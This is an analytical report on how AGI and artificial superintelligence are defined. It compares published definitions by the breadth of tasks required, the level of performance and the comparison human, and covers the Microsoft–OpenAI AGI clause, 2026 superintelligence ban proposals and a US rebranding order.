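# AGI and Artificial Superintelligence: Does "General" Mean Many Tasks, Most Tasks or All Tasks?

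## Narrow, general and superintelligent AI: the terms explained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability over a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning or proving a theorem. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans on virtually all of those tasks. The people who build AI publicly disagree about whether AGI already exists. On 3 September 2026, the American company OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind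 who helped bring the term into use, thought any such declaration premature (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In October, his fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis still expected AGI to be two to three years away (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

The disagreement is partly about what the systems can do, but much of it is about what "AGI" means. Roytburg notes that in March Huang had taken AGI to mean AI that can create a billion-dollar company. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg and Hassabis help to direct, takes it to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Two people using these different definitions could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that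 included Legg, complained that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, and that the ambiguity "fuels subjective claims".

### What the three terms mean

Narrow AI performs well in one field or a few, sometimes better than any human, but is useless elsewhere. A chess engine can beat the world champion but cannot write a shopping list. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes narrow systems as lacking the human ability to adapt their skills to new goals and contexts.

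The term AGI began as a contrast to narrow AI. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition by Mark Gubrud, who was writing about nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A small group of researchers who thought the field had lost its ambition later adopted the term. One of them, Ben Goertzel, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

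The word has had a looser and a stricter use ever since. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, notes that some people apply "AGI" to Gato, a DeepMind system, because a single model can do many different tasks. The more common use also requires the model to do those tasks at roughly human level.

The usual reference point for superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted by AISafety.info, of an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) excludes systems that are superhuman in only a few narrow domains, so a chess engine does not qualify. People most often expect AGI to lead to ASI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design or training of AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next.

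These terms have nothing to do with consciousness, though people still confuse AGI with "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's older term for the thesis that a program could have a mind as people do. Most current definitions are based only on performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies in 2023 and concluded that what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it.

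### Four choices inside every definition

A performance-based definition of AGI or ASI has to specify which tasks count, how many of them the system must do (the breadth), how well it must do each one (the level), and which person or group sets the standard (the comparison human). If the definition omits one of these, readers have to choose it themselves.

METR's own working definition includes all four. It applies only to AI that can take over the vast majority of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects lasting months. The tasks are non-physical work, the breadth is "the vast majority", the level is good enough to do the job without a person, and the comparison human is an expert. Huang's billion-dollar company also fits, though oddly. The only task is one that draws on many skills, the level is a valuation, and the comparison human is one of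 the few founders who have reached it.

Breadth gets most of the attention because "many", "most", "virtually all" and "all" are such plainly different words. But a share of tasks means little without a list of the tasks. If a list has ten entries, one of them "writing", and a system passes six, including writing, it scores 60%. If "writing" is then replaced with eleven separate entries for letters, reports, summaries and so on, all of which the system can do, it passes sixteen of twenty and scores 80%, though the system itself has not changed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that there is no canonical distribution of tasks, no agreed way to add abilities together and no fixed budget of resources for comparing performances. The missing budget is easy to overlook, but a person with a week and a good library is much harder for a system to match than the same person with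 five minutes.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds a concern about who chooses the tasks. Performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party claiming success often chose it. Even a set chosen in good faith reflects judgements about what matters. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on economically valuable work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objects that this ranks economic productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge.

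Tasks also vary in length, and a system may be good only at short ones. Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" framework, summarised by AISafety.info, grades tasks by how long a human would need to do them. A "1-second AGI" can do most things a person does in one second, such as recognising the objects in a picture. A "1-month AGI" could develop a new app. Under this framework, asking whether a system is AGI requires specifying a duration, which makes the question much easier to test.

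### Breadth and level are separate

How many things a system can do is independent of how well it does them, and much of the confusion about AGI comes from treating the two as one. A square can show both, with breadth increasing from left to right and level of performance from bottom to top.

A program that plays chess badly and does nothing else is in the bottom left corner. The pocket calculator is in the top left. Musser gives it as the standard example of a machine that is superhuman and narrow, because it multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can only do arithmetic. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word in a text, are in the bottom right. Their writing was barely coherent, but they could attempt a translation, a poem or a piece of arithmetic, though nobody had built them specifically for any of those tasks. ASI is in the top right,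 broad and far above human level.

AGI belongs on the right-hand side at about the height of human ability, on the border between the lower and upper halves. Getting to ASI means moving right from the calculator, or up from AGI. Whether it also means moving further right from AGI depends on how far right a system has to be to count as AGI, which is the part of the definition still in dispute.

The human level on the vertical axis is "an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, and the early AGI researchers expected machines to pass it. Some people would drop it from the definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, which amounts to applying the term to the whole right-hand side of the square. Agüera y Arcas reasons that predicting the next word takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge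 about the world, so a system trained on this one task can be asked to do an open-ended range of others. By contrast, he observes, many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call ASI, which limits the term to the top right corner.

The square does not cover some objections. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet before it can reason, and should learn better than people do from much less reading. This requirement concerns how efficiently a system learns, and a model could fail it at any position on the square.

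Level and breadth are also both matters of degree, although people often treat breadth as all-or-nothing. As METR describes it, the 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues grades level in five steps, from "Emerging" (equal to unskilled humans) to "Superhuman" (above 100% of skilled humans). It divides breadth only into "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality too, the highest covering the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. Their scale suits this report's question better, because the 2023 framework doesn't distinguish between "many", "most" and "all" tasks and would label all three "general".

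### Which human?

"Human level" is an imprecise standard because people's abilities vary so much. When shown OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", Johnson asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

For specialist work such as translating a Japanese contract into English, whether an AI system reaches "human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. The median adult cannot do the job at all, so almost any usable draft is above median human level. A professional translator is a demanding standard, the best living legal translator is a higher one, and a large firm whose translators and lawyers check each other's work is higher still. The same system could easily beat the median adult, match the professional and lose to the firm. The choice of comparison matters far less on everyday tasks such as recognising a friend's face, which the median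 adult does about as well as anybody.

Definitions of AGI compare it with different people. *From AGI to ASI* compares it with the median human, while METR compares it with an expert. Legg addresses this with two thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony.

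Definitions of AGI are clearer when they specify which human the AI is compared with, but the standard can still shift. One widely cited definition uses a well-educated adult, and Roytburg describes a ten-point list that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up to make that standard concrete. The list includes laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Nearly every well-educated adult can laugh at the right moments, but hardly any could write the screenplay, and an AI that did would have matched a very small number of professionals. The standard can also drop to a child's abilities. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot.

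*The Relativity of AGI* concludes from difficulties like these that "human-level" cannot be part of a theoretical definition. Human competence reflects the particular surroundings people adapted to, which is why they are poor at large-scale arithmetic, and comparing AI with humans is ultimately sociological. That seems right for proving theorems about AGI, but too strict for ordinary purposes, where "as good as a professional translator at contracts" is vague but still usable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the more practical danger that someone who claims a system is human-level, without saying which humans they mean, can quietly pick the ones that are easiest to beat.

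### Why most definitions leave out the body

Most definitions count only cognitive tasks, mainly because physical tasks test a machine's body as well as its intelligence. A robot that fails to mend a tap may have misunderstood the plumbing or may have a clumsy gripper, and the failure alone does not show which. Similarly, a person who loses the use of their hands does not become less intelligent. A second, practical reason is that a program can do office work or research on existing computers, whereas physical work at scale requires many robots. METR treats general-purpose robots that could do virtually all physical tasks as something AGI might lead to, rather than as part of AGI's definition.

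Not everyone accepts excluding physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should have to walk into an unfamiliar American home and make a cup of coffee, which takes physical skill as well as reasoning. Many occupations, such as surgery, combine judgement and dexterity, so it is hard to separate their cognitive tasks from their physical ones. Excluding physical tasks also makes the definitions considerably easier to meet. A system could pass every cognitive task and still be unable to lay bricks or wash a patient, so even "all tasks" in these definitions usually means less than all the work people do.

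### The uneven profile

AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others, so their abilities are often called "jagged", meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. AISafety.info expects this unevenness to last, with AI probably becoming vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at every task. Such a system can count as general under a definition that requires most tasks but not under one that requires all of them.

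## How published definitions word the requirement

A single word such as "most" or "all" can decide whether a system that is good at some tasks and poor at others counts as AGI, and definitions have differed over the years. Superintelligence has meant something close to "better than people at everything" since 1965. The meaning of AGI has changed more. The researchers who popularised the term mainly meant "not narrow", and the requirement that a system handle most or all human tasks came later, largely from the companies trying to build one.

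### Superintelligence before AGI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wrote this three decades before the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". His requirement is about as demanding as a definition can be, since the machine has to beat the best poet at poetry and the best mathematician at mathematics, both by a wide margin. Good was particularly interested in the machine's ability to design other machines, because his argument for an intelligence explosion started from it.

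In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a machine that excels only at problems with checkable answers would not qualify. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community. He argued that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and one person easily outdoes them at some tasks, such as holding a conversation.

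"Practically every" is slightly weaker than Good's "all", and sensibly so, because a machine that surpassed everyone in science, law and literature but wrote mediocre crossword clues would fail Good's definition. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses "virtually all domains of interest", so failures that nobody cares about no longer matter. It also compares the machine with "humans" rather than "the best human brains". Read literally, a system would qualify if it greatly exceeded the average person almost everywhere but still lost to specialists. Bostrom probably didn't intend this, but most people now quote the looser wording.

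The same book describes a "speed superintelligence", which can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A system with exactly human abilities would qualify if it ran on fast enough hardware, so this kind of superintelligence is very close to the strictest kind of AGI.

### When "general" meant "not narrow"

Gubrud's definition of AGI, the first known, was also broad, but only within two sectors. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) he wrote of "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His subject was the balance of power between states, so he counted the tasks involved in running factories and fighting wars, and left out tasks such as teaching a child or comforting a friend. His standard also included the machine's likeness to a brain, which is separate from the tasks it can do.

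Gubrud's usage did not catch on. About five years later, Goertzel was editing a collection of essays on building thinking machines and wanted a better title than "Real AI". Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. They loosely described AGI as software that can solve "a variety of complex problems" in a variety of settings, has some understanding of and control over itself, and can learn to solve problems its makers never had in mind. They contrasted this with narrow AI.

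"A variety" is a much weaker requirement than "practically every field". It excludes the chess engine, but a system that could do thirty quite different things would satisfy it even if people can do thousands. This early description also did not specify which humans to compare the system with. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where "wide" is as vague as "a variety".

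Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. This history makes their claim seem less eccentric, because they required about as much breadth as the people who popularised the term. Their claim fits the rest of the 2007 description less well, since a chatbot of 2023 had little control over itself and did not keep learning from one conversation to the next.

### "Most work" and "all capabilities": the companies' wordings

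OpenAI raised the required breadth in its 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" is at least as demanding as "most", though it gets less attention. Many later definitions require a system to match people, whereas the charter requires it to do better than them. The charter does not specify which people, but the natural comparison is with those who do the work for a living, who are usually much better at it than the average adult.

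What "most" means here depends on how work is measured. Suppose a town has 100 workers. Sixty of them cook, clean, build and look after people, and earn 40% of the town's wages. The other 40 work at desks and earn the remaining 60%. Software that outperforms all the desk workers does most of the town's work by pay, but not by headcount. Unlike most definitions, the charter doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, so on a plain reading cooking and building count.

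Changing prices make the definition even harder to apply. Once software does desk work cheaply, desk work pays less, and its share of the town's wages falls. A system could therefore meet the definition on the day of its release and fail it five years later without getting any worse, because the work it can do no longer accounts for most of the value. Measuring the share at today's prices would solve this, but the charter doesn't specify which date's prices to use.

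The shorter wording that Johnson objected to, "generally smarter than humans", comes from OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. "Generally" could mean in nearly every respect or on the whole, and the first reading requires more breadth. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without defining AGI. He also mentioned superintelligence, as something a handful of companies might come to control, but did not define it.

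Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, prefers "all". In a January 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he described AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans have". He reasons that the human mind is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so its full range is the natural checklist. In principle, this deals with the problem of who chooses the tasks, because the list comes from what people can do and not from what an AI company finds useful. However, the definition doesn't specify how well the system must perform each task. A machine that can tell stories, for example, might tell them as well as an average person or as well as Chekhov.

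Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI is one way to close that gap, because the required level rises along with the list of tasks. Minimal AGI has to match a typical person, and full AGI has to match the most accomplished people. Legg places ASI beyond both. The scheme does not settle whether "general" means most tasks or all of them, but it gives the two answers different names, so people can specify which they mean.

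Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) instead describes "powerful AI", which would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Like the charter, this definition uses the word "most", but its human standard is nearly as demanding as the one in Bostrom's 1998 paper. The system must also be able to use every tool a remote worker has, such as a keyboard and the internet, and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each thinking perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei called the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This describes a large population of workers, whereas most definitions of AGI describe a single worker.

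### Ten thousand experts for ten years

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, is the most explicit attempt by a company to place AGI and ASI on one scale. It defines AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as one person, and more concretely as one that reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, the first such system will probably be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, although they fall short on breadth.

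For ASI, the comparison is with an organisation instead of a person. The system has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. The report defines a group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated set of people could hypothetically achieve, whoever they were and however many the task called for. If one brilliant individual would do better alone than any group, that individual's performance is the standard.

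Any standard based on human performance shifts as people's tools improve. A statistician with a computer can do more than one without, and the statisticians of 2040 may be using AI. If any tool were allowed, humans could never fall behind at any task, because they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task. *From AGI to ASI* avoids this problem by comparing ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. ASI must reliably outperform them and finish at least ten times faster.

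Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour, and the report's figure is some multiple of that. It compares the scale to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Bostrom's 1998 definition did not count a corporation as a superintelligence. The report requires a superintelligence to outperform the corporation at almost everything, which is a much higher standard than Bostrom's "best human brains".

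The report considers an even stricter definition, under which a system is ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes no difference to its performance. The report rejects this definition, partly because it might set a much higher bar and partly because it could wrongly suggest that humans would be obsolete. People would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile, even if they had nothing left to add to its thinking.

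Nobody can run the benchmark they did adopt, because no government will isolate tens of thousands of experts for a decade with 2010 laptops. The nearest evidence is probably the list of famous problems that whole fields have already spent that kind of effort on without success, though this covers only the subjects that keep such lists. The benchmark is still useful as a description because it shows how far apart the two terms are in this report, where AGI means matching an ordinary person and superintelligence means outperforming an industry.

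The paper acknowledges that the two definitions leave a wide gap between them. A system that performed as well as human experts, but no better, across a broad set of tasks would fit neither. The paper says such a system would still arguably be a form of superintelligence.

### The clause that depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on a definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this meant Microsoft's rights would become void once AGI existed. Someone therefore had to be able to determine whether AGI existed. The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform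 humans at most economically valuable work, and no accountant could check whether a system did that.

The two companies seem to have dealt with this by defining AGI in terms of profit. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to these, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A contract needs a test that both sides can check, and both already count profit, which is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work". But profit does not measure breadth. A narrow system that designed a series of enormously profitable drugs could pass, while a system that could do everything a person can do might not if its owner gave it away free.

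Under the new terms that Microsoft and OpenAI published in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The panel makes sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The announcement did not identify the panel's members or the test they would apply.

Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the arrangement that let other companies' programs reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. But it would have kept its rights to the models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI. Microsoft therefore stood to lose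 much less from a declaration than under the original clause, which would have ended its commercial rights altogether.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they appear to have removed both. The terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April do not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, as did the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026).

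OpenAI and Microsoft had good reason to define AGI precisely, but they tried a profit figure, then a panel, and ended up using calendar dates. When Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, reaching AGI no longer had contractual consequences, because under the April terms no payment depends on it. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel, and OpenAI's revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would have depended on the answer.

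### Bans on superintelligence

People who want to prohibit superintelligence also have to define it, and their temptation is the opposite of that of a company claiming to have built it. Their definition needs to be loose enough to cover dangerous systems but strict enough to exclude products already on sale.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, concerns systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a strict requirement, close to Good's definition, though "essentially" softens it. The signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work is safe and controllable. The Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), whose lawyers draft bills for senators,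 quoted the call for a prohibition in a March draft. Because the draft's moratorium covered the construction of AI data centres, which are much easier to define, it did not depend on a definition of superintelligence.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Three descriptions of what the ban would cover appeared over three weeks, and the descriptions differ, perhaps more than their writers realised.

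The broadest definition is in the summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September. It covers AI whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of humans over "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that standard. "Match" and "a broad range" are terms used to define AGI. *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and the summary's wording would ban such a system as a superintelligence. It would very possibly also ban several chatbots that millions of people use.

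Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the same day Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which is a far higher standard. The bill the two lawmakers unveiled on 23 September no longer included "match". The Associated Press had an early copy, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the target as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the system would exceed human cognition "across domains". Dropping "match" excludes systems that only equal humans, but it is still unclear which humans a system must exceed and in how many domains.

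Under the bill's second test, which ignores breadth, a system counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A program that was brilliant at designing viruses but could do nothing else might qualify, though Bostrom would have called it narrow. Casar pointed to a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Listing dangers in this way may be the better approach for a safety law, because a system can be dangerous without being able to do many things, but it makes "superintelligence" a name for whatever lawmakers want to stop.

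Imprecise wording in the bill would have serious consequences, since some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

While Sanders and Casar were trying to ban superintelligence, President Donald Trump was using the name for all AI. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would use it because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* noted the same day that the term already had another meaning. A week later, Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

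Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence. That statute describes machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It requires no particular breadth or level of ability and no comparison with humans, so it covers spam filters and film recommendation software. The White House justified the new name by saying that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. Even if that is true of the few most advanced models, the name also applies to much simpler systems.

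The executive order has had little legal effect so far. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them, and that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. Its effect could grow, because the president's science adviser has to propose a statutory definition of SI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, he had 60 days to draft it, until 28 November. Wiley also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international technical standards.

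Some of that drift has already happened. Giella found federal agencies using both terms in December, sometimes on the same page. The State Department calls one project its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was defending the older meaning, but he did not define that bar.

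People in the industry still use "superintelligence" in its old sense or a more extreme one. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The number is meaningless because there is no unit of smartness, but he clearly did not mean narrow systems.

### The wordings side by side

The table gives the main definitions in order of date. Where an author left a choice open, it says so.

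| Text | Term | Breadth | Level | Comparison human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | Far above | The cleverest person |
| Gubrud, 1997 | AGI | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Rivals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | Practically every field | Much smarter | The best human brains |
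| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | AGI | A variety of problems and settings | Open | Open |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds | "Humans" |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | AGI | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms | "Humans" |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023, as reported | AGI | None | About $100 billion in profit | None |
| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI | Most relevant fields | Smarter | A Nobel Prize winner |
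| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI | All human cognitive capabilities | Open | "Humans" |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly outperforms | All humans |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks people typically can do | Matches | A typical person |
| Legg | Full AGI | The whole range of human cognition | Matches, including the rarest achievements | The most accomplished people |
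| *From AGI to ASI*, 2026 | AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Matches | The median human |
| *From AGI to ASI*, 2026 | ASI | Virtually all tasks and domains | Exceeds, in a tenth of the time or less | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts |
| Sanders and Casar, summary, 2026 | ASI | A broad range of domains or tasks | Matches or exceeds | Open |
| Executive order, 2026 | Super Intelligence | None | None | None |

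In the AGI rows, the requirement has generally become stricter, from "a variety" in 2007 to "most" in 2018 and "all" in Hassabis's definition. The exceptions are Gubrud's early definition, which was close to "any", and a 2026 Google DeepMind report, which went back to "most" while Hassabis, who heads the company, was still saying "all". The most likely reason for the overall change is that language models made the old meaning too easy to satisfy, since any free chatbot can write a sonnet and explain a tax form. People who say that the goalposts have moved are right about the wording, but the term was meant to distinguish ambitious systems from chess engines, and it would not be useful for that if it applied to every chatbot.

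Definitions of superintelligence have hardly changed in breadth, apart from the two that politicians wrote in 2026. Good's "all" and the Google DeepMind report's "virtually all" are nearly the same. The standard of comparison has grown, from the cleverest person to an organisation the size of a research field. As a result, the stricter definitions of AGI are now as broad as most definitions of ASI, and differ from them only in the level of performance they require and the humans they use for comparison.

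Sanders and Casar's summary overlaps with nearly every definition of AGI in the table, and the executive order overlaps with all of them. Amodei's powerful AI falls short of ASI on breadth, since "most relevant fields" is less than "virtually all". It may exceed the ASI threshold on the other two criteria, because millions of fast copies of a Nobel Prize winner are a bigger workforce than tens of thousands of experts, provided the copies can coordinate.

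A full AGI that matched the best physicist at physics, the best composer at composing, and the best person in every other field would greatly exceed any individual person in virtually all domains, since nobody is outstanding in more than a few. It would therefore satisfy Bostrom's 2014 wording of superintelligence, at least on a literal reading, but not his 1998 wording, which requires the machine to be much smarter than the best brains in each field.

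## Whether requiring all tasks turns AGI into superintelligence

If AGI has to reach human level on every cognitive task, the first system to qualify will probably be far better than people at most of them. AI abilities are uneven, and the stronger ones keep improving while the weakest catches up to human level. AI Impacts (2014), a project that researches the future of AI, warned that the first machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill might look "very super-human" rather than "human-level".

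The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with computers as a flood slowly rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination are the peaks. Under an "all tasks" rule, AGI arrives only when the flood covers the highest peak. In this picture, a machine that met the rule would already far exceed humans at lowland tasks such as arithmetic.

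Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes Moravec's passage and extends its argument. He counts a system as general only if it can learn anything that any agent could learn, including things no human can, such as estimating what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice. This definition makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing and excludes people from being general intelligences, but few people who talk about AGI mean anything so broad.

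Yampolskiy is more persuasive about the opposite extreme. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explains that most people can't either. Nobody would build this on purpose, because arithmetic and memory are so easy for computers. A human-level AI that is no better than people at anything is therefore a very unlikely product.

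### Ten kinds of task

A made-up example shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose there are ten kinds of cognitive task, each scored so that the median human gets 0 and the best human alive gets 1. A score of 2 is then as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. A system starts with scores of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5, −2 and −2.5, and gains 0.5 a year on every task.

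| Year | Tasks at or above the median human | Tasks at or above the best human | Tasks at 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If "general" means many tasks, and five out of ten is many, this system is AGI from the start. It becomes AGI after one year if "general" means a bare majority, after four years if it means nine tasks, and after five if it means all ten. By year 5, the system matches or beats the best human alive on eight of the ten tasks and has only just reached the median on its worst task.

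If superintelligence means a score of 2 or more on every task, it arrives at year 9, however AGI is defined. AGI arrives nine years before that under "many", eight under a bare "most" and four under "all".

If every task started at −2.5 instead, none would reach the median until year 5, when all ten would reach it together. The choice between "many", "most" and "all" would then make no difference to the date. The system would also still be well below the best human at every task on that date.

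The assumption that every ability improves at the same rate is doubtful, but it has some support. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for each of several AI systems. The systems differed in overall level, but their profiles had much the same shape, with language among the strongest capabilities and action planning among the weakest. Equal gains would produce this pattern. However, the study compared different systems, so it does not show how one line of systems develops over the years.

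### How much of the gap remains

An "all tasks" AGI is close to superintelligence when measured by the number of tasks already at that level. When the uneven system qualifies as AGI, it scores 2 or more, the superintelligent level, on six tasks, while the even system reaches that level on none. Yet both are four years from superintelligence, because each system's weakest ability must rise from 0 to 2 at 0.5 a year, however good the other nine are.

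A weak ability that delays AGI therefore delays superintelligence too. Suppose the system's score on its weakest task rises by only 0.25 a year, while its other scores still rise by 0.5. The weakest score reaches the median at year 10, when the next-weakest is already at 3, and reaches 2 at year 18. On the day it qualified as AGI, this system would look even more superhuman than the original one, but it would be eight years from superintelligence instead of four.

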